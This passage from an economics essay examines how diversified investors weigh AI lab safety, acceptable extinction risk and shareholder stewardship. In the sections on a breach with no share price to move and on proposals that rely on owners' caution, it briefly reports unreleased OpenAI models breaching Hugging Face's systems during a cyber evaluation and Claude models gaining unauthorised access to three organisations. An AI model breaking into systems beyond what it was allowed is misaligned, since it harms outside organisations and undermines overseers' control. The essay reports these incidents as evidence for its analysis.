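The competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole hasn't gained them.

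Let N be the number of companies and d the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Let β measure how quickly accidents fall as a company adds safety data. When the companies do their own safety work, the competitive level of safety data divided by the level that maximises joint profit is

[(2 + d(N − 2))/(2 − d)]^(1/(1 + β)).

With five companies, a similarity of 0.8 and β equal to 1, the ratio is about 1.9. A common owner who could set every company's safety budget would cut safety data by almost half, and accident costs per sale would nearly double, leaving customers worse off.

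Competition can even produce more safety than would maximise the total of companies' profits and customers' gains from trade, by about 9% in the same example. That total leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so this doesn't show that the companies are more careful than is best for society.

A universal owner in Tsoy's model would therefore want more safety work from the provider and less from the companies that use its models. It could also gain from regulation, because a moderate minimum safety standard for the provider raises the industry's profit as long as the companies do some safety work of their own. The standard makes the provider do work that its customers would collectively have paid for. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

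The case for less safety downstream applies only to harms that stay within the industry. If a travel agency's AI agent could damage a bank's systems, the universal owner would also have to count the bank's losses, which the agency's competitors don't bear.

### A breach with no share price to move

In July 2026, OpenAI harmed another company while testing the cyber abilities of models it had not yet released. The models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face reported the incident, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

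Investors could not directly reprice either company because neither had listed shares. A private company's value usually becomes visible only when it raises money or someone sells a stake, and by then many other things will have changed. Investors could have sold shares in OpenAI's listed partners, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether they did. The breach therefore provides no evidence about whether investors penalize unsafe labs.

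The direct cost would have been hard to see in share prices anyway. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). For a company worth as much as Anthropic, $100 million is less than 0.01% of its value, far below an ordinary day's movement in its shares.

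A larger reaction would require investors to change their expectations. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) described how the breach led to a wider debate about AI companies, and stricter rules could cost a lab far more than compensation. But the breach also showed how capable the models were, which might have attracted customers. Even if OpenAI had been listed, its share price would have combined both effects. To isolate the cost of unsafe conduct, researchers would need many incidents at listed labs, including some that revealed nothing new about what the models could do.

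### Safety that pays for itself

Customers' fear of mistakes is the clearest commercial reason for a lab to do safety work. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. In another survey, more than 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for advanced AI. These are stated intentions, and the report's insurers stand to benefit from them, but the survey results fit Tsoy's argument that customers will pay more for a safer model.

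Certification may help a lab turn safety into sales. Fortune (2025) reported AIUC's argument that insurance backed by a safety standard gives businesses a reason to adopt AI sooner. AIUC compared its standard to SOC-2, a security certificate that start-ups use to reassure large customers.

There is less evidence that safer companies get cheaper insurance. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, says some insurers examine a customer's AI systems and governance before agreeing to cover that customer. Safer companies can therefore get insurance that others can't, but this doesn't show how much they save on premiums. Older industries provide better examples. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity. In medicine, a project that pooled malpractice claims led to better practices. Trout and colleagues credit those practices with helping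 to reduce deaths sharply while insurance became easier to get.

Preventing outages can also be worth the money, though often not to the lab alone. A hypothetical lab with $60 billion in yearly revenue earns about $164 million a day. It would not spend $300 million to prevent a one-day outage if lost revenue were its only concern. If the outage also cost listed customers $1 billion, a universal owner would want the lab to spend the money.

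Safety work may benefit the portfolio more by speeding up adoption than by preventing accidents. By the earlier estimate, getting AI's eventual gains a month sooner adds about 0.13% to a portfolio's value. If more reliable models brought those gains a month forward at half of a $100 billion fund's companies, the fund would gain about $60 million. Lowering the chance of the Lloyd's scenario by one percentage point would be worth about $5 million to the same fund.

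Labs can expect to earn this money only from safety that customers notice. A business can check whether an AI agent sends invoices to the right people, but it can't easily check whether an unreleased model could escape from a test and break into another company. A lab that prevents such a breach may therefore win no extra sales.

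## How much risk of extinction would a return-maximising investor accept?

A week without payments would make a universal owner slightly poorer, but human extinction would leave nobody to own the portfolio. Even so, an investor who cares only about expected wealth would accept some risk of extinction for a large enough reward.

Suppose faster AI development raises the portfolio's value by a fraction g if humanity survives, and adds Δp to the chance of extinction. (This g is different from the growth rate in the interest-rate formula.) A portfolio worth 1 then becomes worth 1 + g with probability 1 − Δp, and nothing otherwise. The investor accepts if

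(1 − Δp)(1 + g) > 1,

which is the same as

Δp < g/(1 + g).

| Gain from acceleration | Largest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 3.6% | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 23 points |
| 100% | 50 points |
| 900% | 90 points |

The first two rows use the earlier estimates of what a market-wide portfolio gains from getting AI a year sooner. The third row uses the simple estimate of what a year's delay costs an S&P 500 fund, and the fourth uses the assumed gain from AI's eventual arrival. If other dangers already give humanity a 20% chance of extinction, every limit falls by a fifth, because the investor is less likely to survive to enjoy the gain.

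Applying the rule repeatedly leads to very large risks. An investor who takes ten gambles, each offering a 3.6% gain for a 3.5% risk of extinction, ends up with a 42% larger portfolio and a 30% chance of extinction. Ten gambles that each double the portfolio at a 50% risk of extinction leave about one chance in a thousand of survival, with a portfolio 1,024 times as large. An investor who considers only expected wealth would not object to either series, because neither lowers it.

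### Three ways to count extinction

The rule treats extinction as a return of −100%. Chow and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that it applies to both shares and bonds.

A fund manager may ignore the risk of extinction. Managers' rankings and bonuses usually depend on how their funds perform against a benchmark, and extinction would take every fund and benchmark to zero together. If clients judge performance only in futures where people survive, any gain in those futures would justify, for the manager, any risk short of certain extinction.

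An investor can reasonably ignore extinction when choosing which shares to buy, because no share protects against it. But ignoring it is a mistake when voting on how fast a lab should develop AI, because the vote may change the chance of extinction.

A pension fund could instead count extinction as the death of its members. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how much to spend on safety. For a member with $200,000 in the fund, a 3.6% gain is worth $7,200, which justifies adding only about 0.07 percentage points to her risk of death.

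| How the investor counts extinction | Acceptable risk for a 3.6% gain | Acceptable risk for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Return of −100% | 3.5 points | 50 points |
| Not at all | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| Death of a member with $200,000 saved | 0.07 points | 2 points |

For the family with $12,600 in shares, a 3.6% gain justifies an extinction risk of less than one in 20,000. A retired member in poor health has fewer years to lose and might accept a higher risk.

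Even the third method leaves out one reason extinction is worse for parents than their own death alone. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), parents can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, whose lives they also value. They can't offset the risk of extinction this way, because the children would die too.

### Why risk aversion changes the answer

AI might benefit pension scheme members in ways besides a larger pension, since it could raise almost everyone's standard of living. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) compares these gains with the risk of extinction.

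Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of a year of life. It is about $250,000 in the United States, where average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. He sets the value of being dead at zero and uses γ for risk aversion, as in the interest-rate formula. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, a person's yearly welfare from consuming c is

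u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Welfare is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold and 7 if it becomes infinite. An immediate, permanent doubling therefore raises welfare by only a twelfth. The break-even rule, with g as the gain in welfare instead of wealth, gives a maximum acceptable extinction risk of 7.7%. An investor who counted only wealth would accept a 50% risk for the same doubling.

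Jones then adds normal economic growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts AI. The largest risk worth taking is

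1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is about 1, welfare keeps rising as people get richer, so a large enough increase in wealth can justify almost any risk. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already close to it. Infinite consumption is then worth little more than 10% growth, particularly since ordinary growth would eventually bring people near the ceiling.

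In a simpler version, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10% divided by 1%, or 10. With γ at 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and takes a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and takes a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, because the stopping point falls to 5 and a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption.

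Somebody who values only wealth always values a year of life at exactly one year of consumption. That person never stops in either case, just as the investor in the break-even rule keeps accepting new gambles.

Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption benefits them more. By this logic, the richest tenth of American households, who own most of the shares, should accept less risk than people who own none.

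The people who run AI labs may accept more risk than their investors would. Jones (2025) suggested in a set of slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values of risk aversion (γ) from 0.7 to 2. Most estimates for individuals are towards the upper end of this range, but they note that a few unusually risk-tolerant people may decide whether to deploy AI. A pension fund that leaves the decision to a lab's founders may therefore be accepting a risk that its members would refuse.

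### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that somebody would build advanced AI and asked what making it safer is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

His baseline assumes that:

- the chance of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years;
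- spending can eliminate at most half of that risk;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated;
- people place no value on future generations.

Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time. The recommended share of GDP falls to 5.9% if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

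Jones then drew the main assumptions at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the draws it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so the case for at least some spending is stronger than the case for any particular percentage.

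For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, and the pandemic was much shorter than his ten-year period.

An investor who counted only wealth would pay far less to reduce extinction risk than the people in Jones's baseline. Valued at 20 times their yearly profit, American companies are worth about 2.4 years of GDP. Lowering the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point raises the companies' expected value by about $270 billion. In Jones's baseline, people would pay about $52 trillion over ten years for the same reduction, almost 200 times as much.

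But $270 billion is still a lot of money. By this measure, lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $8 billion to shareholders, so even an owner that ignored its members' lives should support inexpensive safety work that lowers the risk.

### Can market prices reveal the risk?

Investors usually learn about a danger by watching what others pay to protect themselves against it. Extinction is different because, unlike after a market crash, nobody could collect on a winning bet. Trout notes that insurers can't sell cover against extinction for the same reason. A compulsory premium could still discourage dangerous behaviour, but it would work as a tax on risk instead of paying for losses.

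Extinction risk can affect prices in advance, because people who expect no future save less. In the earlier interest-rate formula, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point to the real interest rate. If nothing else changes, the same risk lowers the price of a share portfolio from 20 times profit to about 16.7 times.

An investor who foresees extinction could try to profit from that forecast. In the January 2023 post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested borrowing cheaply and spending the money now, or betting that interest rates will rise. They thought investors could make more than $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone if markets were badly underestimating advanced AI.

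A bet on higher rates pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. Investors can also borrow to spend, but only as much as lenders allow, and someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction has to plan for the 80% chance of having to repay. Investors who see the danger may therefore trade too little to move prices.

There is some evidence that people save less and get less education when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study of a new AIDS treatment in Malawi, where people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies concern individuals, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest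 rates.

Even if investors responded perfectly, interest rates would be hard to interpret, because expected growth also raises them, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note in summarising a later version of this argument. The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors can lower rates, because people save more to prepare for it. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, unequal gains from AI also push rates down. Fear of extinction could therefore raise rates while other fears about AI lower them, leaving little visible change.

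Low rates would rule out only fairly large risks. At the end of 2022, the 30-year US real rate was 1.6%. If people had no impatience, expected 1% growth and had a γ of 1, the simple formula would allow a 0.6% yearly chance of extinction, or about 16% over 30 years. The possible risk would be higher if demand for safe assets was holding rates down.

Comparing one asset with another doesn't solve the problem. Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if they survive. Suppose two bonds pay in ten years, and investors come to see a 10% chance of extinction before then. Both prices fall by 10%, so their ratio stays the same. Extinction risk can still narrow the premium on AI shares, as in Chen's model, but so can lower expectations of AI profits.

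Andrews and Farboodi used this result to study the fall in bond yields around AI releases. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that paid on the same date. At maturities of nine years or more, the ratio of their prices rose, though the increase was only marginally significant. Investors thinking extinction less likely therefore can't be the only reason yields fell, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of the fall, if any, this explains. Their model also treats extinction and unlimited abundance alike, because extra money would be worthless in both.

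A universal owner therefore has to estimate how dangerous a lab is from other evidence, such as tests of the lab's models, because it can't infer from a calm market that the lab is safe enough.

### Lives lost by waiting

The strongest argument for accepting a larger risk is that AI might save lives. In Jones's main calculation, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Extra consumption soon adds little to well-being, but a longer life directly offsets the risk of death. In one of Jones's examples, AI doubles life expectancy and people don't discount the future, so society would accept a 50% chance of extinction. An investor who cares only about wealth would accept the same risk to double a portfolio.

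Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. At γ = 2, if the singularity doesn't affect health, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI instead halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

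The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches similar numbers by counting only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that advanced AI could give them 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it then raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

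which allows a risk of up to 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

These limits compare AI now with no AI ever, but a universal owner is more likely to face a choice between AI now and AI a little later. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would end nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay benefits people alive today if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's model, one extra month at the racing pace lowers it by more than that when the danger is 75%.

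Bostrom also finds that waiting is often best when the danger is substantial and safety research is making progress, though the best delay is usually less than ten years. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to Jones's model, and a 2025 correction showed that some of them were worthwhile there too.

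One objection is that these calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only extinction prevents every future generation from existing. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse would lower his limits on acceptable risk. Bostrom likewise said, when introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, that he had left out future generations and other factors that matter to the overall decision.

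In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he sees the race to build superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. The mortality argument favours delay for someone who thinks the danger is that high and near.

A return-maximising investor would count longer lives only for their effect on profits. A traditional pension fund might even lose money if people lived longer. At a real interest rate of 3%, paying a retired teacher $30,000 a year for 20 years costs about $446,000 today, but paying her for centuries costs about $1 million. Her fund would need more than twice the assets to keep its promise, although she would be far better off.

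A return-maximising investor should also count AI's effect on other threats to its portfolio. Bostrom suggests that well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend against engineered diseases. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them, a year's delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Δp in the break-even rule is then the extinction risk from AI that acceleration adds, minus those 0.1 points.

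## Do large investors act on the interest of the whole portfolio?

A universal owner that has worked out how fast it wants AI to develop still has to get companies to go at that pace. It depends on directors who each run a single company, and often on a fund manager that earns much the same whether or not it presses those companies. Legal scholars have argued for several years about whether such an owner can get companies to do what it wants. Their arguments were mostly about oil companies and climate change, but many also apply to AI labs.

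### When competitors fill the gap

Kahan and Rock expect little from universal owners when a measure lowers the value of the company carrying it out. They examine Condon's oil example, in which BlackRock makes ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their emissions by 40% and both companies' shares fall by 20%. BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to their other holdings, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

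The $3.4 billion gain disappears if extra output from other producers cancels more than 35% of the benefit. Kahan and Rock cite an estimate that other producers would replace around half of any lost output, which would turn the gain into a loss of about $1.5 billion.

The United States alone has about 9,000 independent oil producers, but only a handful of companies can build a leading AI model. A lab that holds back a model therefore has fewer competitors that could supply its customers instead, though one may be enough, because software can reach customers everywhere within days. Competitors might also slow down. In Gan's model of racing labs, when one lab slowed to the safer pace, its rivals cut their own research too. An investor would have to predict how competitors would respond, and an index fund keeps its fees low by not studying companies in that much detail.

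Kahan and Rock are more hopeful about measures that don't benefit competitors. If ExxonMobil fitted its offices with expensive energy-saving windows, no other oil company would gain customers or drill more as a result. Similarly, stronger barriers around the systems where a lab tests its unreleased models would cost the lab money but drive away few customers. Customers may well leave, however, if a lab holds back a finished model for three months.

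The easiest requests are those that barely change the company's value, because the investor only needs to know whether the measure helps its other holdings. It doesn't have to estimate how much the measure helps them, which is much harder.

### Whom do directors serve?

According to Kahan and Rock, directors under American corporate law are supposed to raise the value of their company for all its shareholders. If Microsoft's directors delayed a profitable product to protect the banks and airlines that index funds also own, shareholders who own only Microsoft would lose money and get nothing in return. Kahan and Rock think such a policy could lead to lawsuits, and that the legal risk grows, partly because of antitrust law, as investors get better at acting together. They expect universal owners to act alone and to present whatever they ask for as good for the company.

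Gordon replied in 2023 that directors already favour some shareholders over others. In one of his examples, Sinclair Oil made a subsidiary it majority-owned pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for oil exploration. The Delaware Supreme Court treated this as an ordinary business decision. If directors may favour a controlling shareholder, Gordon sees no reason they may not also favour diversified investors, who own most of the typical large company.

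Diversified investors also press companies to adopt standard rules, such as electing the whole board every year. They do this because they expect the rules to help the average company, even though some companies would be better off without them.

These examples show that directors have a lot of freedom, but they are weaker evidence that a board can openly harm its own company to help others. In the Sinclair case, every shareholder of the subsidiary received dividends in proportion to their shares, whereas a shareholder who owned only Microsoft would receive nothing from a safer banking system.

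Gordon's other legal argument fits AI better. Directors are allowed to decide how far ahead to look, so a board that expects a climate disaster to ruin its own company can cut emissions for that company's sake. Similarly, a lab's directors could delay a release because an accident might destroy the lab, without appealing to investors' portfolios. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that such a charter gives directors more room to sacrifice profit.

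Gordon accepts that the practical barriers are serious. He agrees that investors have little reason to back an ExxonMobil production cut that Saudi Aramco would offset, unless the campaign is a step towards government limits. He also thinks the outcome depends on "whether the shareholders will go for it", since they can vote out directors who give up too much profit.

Gordon suspects that investors' exposure to immediate stock market returns shapes what they will support, and he notes that the United States is partly a petrostate. But oil and gas companies are a small part of the US index, while AI-related companies are up to half of it. If he is right, American investors should be even less willing to support a slowdown in AI than a cut in oil production.

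### How far an index fund's influence reaches

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, measured some of these barriers for climate change. He studied the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Insiders own more than 5% of the shares in two thirds of these companies. Outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, insiders own more than 20% of the shares in 94% of them. Insiders with stakes that large can usually frustrate an index fund's campaign.

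Several AI companies are at least as well protected. The founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each, which gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta. OpenAI has no public shareholders.

Tallarita also estimated how much of the damage from climate change index funds would bear. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and produce 15% of its output, but they provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies held by BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Those funds therefore have little financial reason to prevent damage in some of the places where it will be worst. The tilt towards rich countries also gives the funds a large stake in the American companies that profit from faster AI development.

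His next objection is that investors care too little about the distant future. Suppose a measure taken in 2023 would produce $1 trillion of benefits for the whole market in 2150. At a discount rate of 2%, which is within the range experts recommend for climate damage, a fund that owns 1% of the world economy would pay up to $809 million for it. At 7%, which is closer to what stock market investors expect to earn, the fund would pay no more than $2 million.

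This objection is much weaker for AI. If the same $1 trillion benefit came after five years, the fund would pay about $9.1 billion at a 2% discount rate and $7.1 billion at 7%. An investor who expects the main dangers of AI within a few years would make nearly the same decision at either rate.

Tallarita's last objection is that large managers run many funds with conflicting interests. He looked at the 20 BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil. Under plausible assumptions, many of them would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but raised the value of the whole market.

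A manager would have the same problem with AI. Suppose a safety rule lowers the value of AI-related companies by 4% but raises the value of all others by 5% because it makes a costly accident less likely.

| Fund | Weight of AI-related companies | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| AI and chip fund | 100% | −4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 48.68% | +0.6% |
| World index fund | 31% | +2.2% |

One firm may manage all three funds, and it owes a separate legal duty to the clients of each. If it supports the rule, clients of the chip fund can complain that it used their votes against their interests.

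Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, asks whether diversified investors would want their managers to act in the interest of the whole portfolio, given these frictions and the other tools available to them. Tallarita thinks relying on index funds could do harm, because voters who believe that investors are dealing with climate change may be less willing to accept regulation that raises their energy bills. Voters who thought BlackRock was restraining the AI labs might likewise see less need for AI laws.

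### What managers earn from a safer market

An asset owner such as a pension fund keeps the whole gain when its shares rise, but an asset manager gains only through its fees. If a manager charges 0.05% a year, the $3.4 billion gain in Condon's example brings it $1.7 million a year. That might still pay for a modest campaign. Kahan and Rock accept that fees generally give managers an incentive to raise the value of the shares they manage, though a much weaker one than ownership would.

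Fees can also give managers a reason to oppose a measure that benefits their clients overall, because managers charge more for some funds than for others. Suppose a manager charges 0.4% a year for a technology fund and 0.04% for a broad index fund. If a safety measure lowered the value of the technology fund by $1 billion and raised the value of the index fund by $8 billion, the clients would be $7 billion richer overall. But the manager would lose $4 million a year in fees on the technology fund and gain only $3.2 million on the index fund.

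If an asset manager charges higher fees for funds that specialise in AI shares, its fee income is more sensitive to the price of those shares than its clients' total wealth is.

Asset owners have a stronger reason to think about the whole market, and some say they do. Tallarita reports that in 2017 the head of Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund said the fund's returns depended mainly on how the whole market performed. The fund would therefore hire social and environmental experts to try to improve the market as a whole.

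Investors also differ in how much AI affects them. Kahan and Rock point out that lenders are less exposed than shareholders to climate change, because companies pay them first and their loans end on a fixed date. Similarly, a pension fund that holds mostly bonds would gain less from an AI boom and lose less in a moderate accident than one that holds mostly shares.

### Proposals that rely on owners' caution

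Friedman (2026) argues in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* that governments are too divided to agree on rules for AI. He argues that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments could take a large part in controlling AI instead, because a disaster anywhere would cost them money. He proposes a compact whose members would invest only in companies and through managers that met agreed standards, which might include independent safety audits and human oversight of AI in critical decisions.

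Managers would report on the companies they hold, and members would pass the results to a non-profit organisation, which would publish anonymous benchmarks so that each member could compare its risk with the others'. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass an independent audit before raising money from members.

Friedman takes as his model the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers set up in 1971 to pool data on losses that no single insurer could estimate well. He also cites the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which investors used to press American companies in South Africa on labour and civil rights. That precedent is mixed, because Leon Sullivan gave up on the principles ten years later and called for a boycott.

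According to Friedman, the institutions he has in mind manage more than $75 trillion, equal to about 70% of world GDP. GDP measures only one year's output, so this does not mean that they own 70% of the world economy. Their power over AI companies also depends on how they invest. When a pension fund buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous shareholder, so refusing to buy them does not directly deprive Microsoft of money.

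The compact would have more influence over companies that need new money. AI-related borrowers issued nearly half of this year's investment-grade bonds, and AI start-ups received 87% of venture capital, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo cited in 华尔街见闻's *如何回避AI？* (2026). Pension funds supply much of both kinds of money. If enough of them refused, a lab would have to borrow from others, probably at a higher interest rate.

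Friedman assumes that owners exposed to the whole economy will want more safety. He is probably right about audits and disclosure, because these cost little compared with the losses they might prevent. The same owners could reasonably oppose a long delay meant to prevent a limited accident, but his compact doesn't require such a delay. He also has a business interest in investor data. The Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, a reprint of his article, identifies him as a co-founder of Novata, which collects sustainability data for private-market investors.

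Angelo Calvello, a consultant and a trustee of a police pension fund, made a narrower argument in a 2026 column for Institutional Investor. Trustees have a legal duty to investigate foreseeable risks that could seriously affect their investments. Calvello thinks the safety risks of the most advanced AI now meet that test. He cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's disclosure soon afterwards that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Two of the three learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them.

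Calvello says investors' existing policies on "responsible AI" mostly cover bias, privacy, transparency and job losses. He wants investors to ask whether a system will behave as intended under stress. A pension fund could ask a private equity manager who outside the company can verify its controls, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has the authority to halt a deployment and has ever used it.

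Calvello believes few asset owners ask such questions. He cites no survey, but his view is consistent with the Oxford Martin roundtables, which found that the field pays little attention to investors' influence over AI.

His argument establishes a duty to ask about the risk, but not a duty to slow anything down. A trustee could learn exactly how dangerous a lab is, decide that the expected profit is worth the danger, and still have investigated properly. Better answers would at least let an owner estimate the potential harm, which it can't infer from share prices.

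In his 2025 proposal, Bostrom also wants AI companies to have shareholders all over the world, but his argument doesn't depend on those shareholders being cautious. He hopes that powerful people and governments with shares in a leading lab would defend its property rights instead of trying to seize it. Rival countries could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and might then be less willing to join a risky race. He also thinks wide ownership would spread the gains more evenly than an American government project would, and that it is realistic because AI companies already work roughly this way.

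In Bostrom's plan, safety comes mainly from government rules. The host government could block a dangerous product or stop development until a lab met its standards. Shareholders might have little say in any case. In his illustrative version, anybody could buy shares with one vote each, while founders and other key parties might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. A founder who held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but a universal owner could have a large financial interest in the lab and almost no influence over it.

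### What investors have asked AI companies for

In June 2026, investors with $1.15 trillion under management pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed the effort (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). This is an example of a universal owner publicly questioning an AI company. But the campaign concerned what customers do with Alphabet's technology, and a report on monitoring would cost the company little.

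That same month, Walmart's shareholders rejected a proposal about AI's effect on workers' well-being, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026). Some may have thought automation would raise their returns, while others may have expected to learn nothing useful from another report.

SOC Investment Group (2026), which works with union-sponsored pension funds, has submitted a proposal for Amazon's 2027 annual meeting. SOC wants Amazon to disclose the returns on its data centres, its own AI models and its stakes in AI labs, and to say how much revenue it would need to match the returns of the past ten years. Amazon's yearly capital spending rose from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026. Over the latest twelve months, the company spent $42 billion more than its operations brought in.

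Such a proposal could slow AI down if it led Amazon to build fewer data centres. But its supporters would be acting as careful owners of Amazon, and an investor who owned only Amazon shares would have just as much reason to vote for it.

For comparison, shareholder proposals of all kinds won average support of 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years, although investors submitted fewer of them (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). At a company with a dominant founder, the overall percentage can understate support among other shareholders. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal that wins 20% overall, half of the other votes were in favour.

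Investors may soon have fewer chances to vote on such proposals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is preparing to hand oversight of them to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. The current federal rule requires companies to put eligible proposals on the ballot. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) urged Congress in early December to oppose rescinding the rule.

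Even an investor that wants more AI safety may have good reason to stay silent. Suppose a $5 million safety campaign would prevent accidents and so raise the total value of listed companies by $400 million. A pension fund that owns 1% of the market would gain $4 million, so it would lose $1 million by running the campaign alone. An asset manager that holds 10% of the market for its clients and charges a 0.05% annual fee would gain $20,000 a year in fees. Both would benefit if someone else paid for the campaign. Investors' silence is therefore poor evidence that they prefer faster AI development.

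Support for a measure that clearly lowered a lab's profit while protecting other companies would be much stronger evidence that investors act in the interest of the whole portfolio, because they would be accepting a loss on one holding for the sake of the rest. None of the requests to Alphabet, Walmart or Amazon involved that trade-off.

### Funds that hold fewer US shares

Investors' behaviour has changed most clearly in what they buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that several large pension funds, including Australian Retirement Trust, La Caisse of Canada and the British People's Pension, held a smaller proportion of US shares than a global index (cited in Stenlund, 2026, *Pensionsjättar minskar exponeringen mot USA*). People's Pension had cut the US part of its global shares from 53% to 49% since the end of 2025, compared with about 64% in the index. In a survey of 430 institutions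 by the consultancy Marsh, about a third planned to reduce their US shares over the next year, twice the proportion of the year before.

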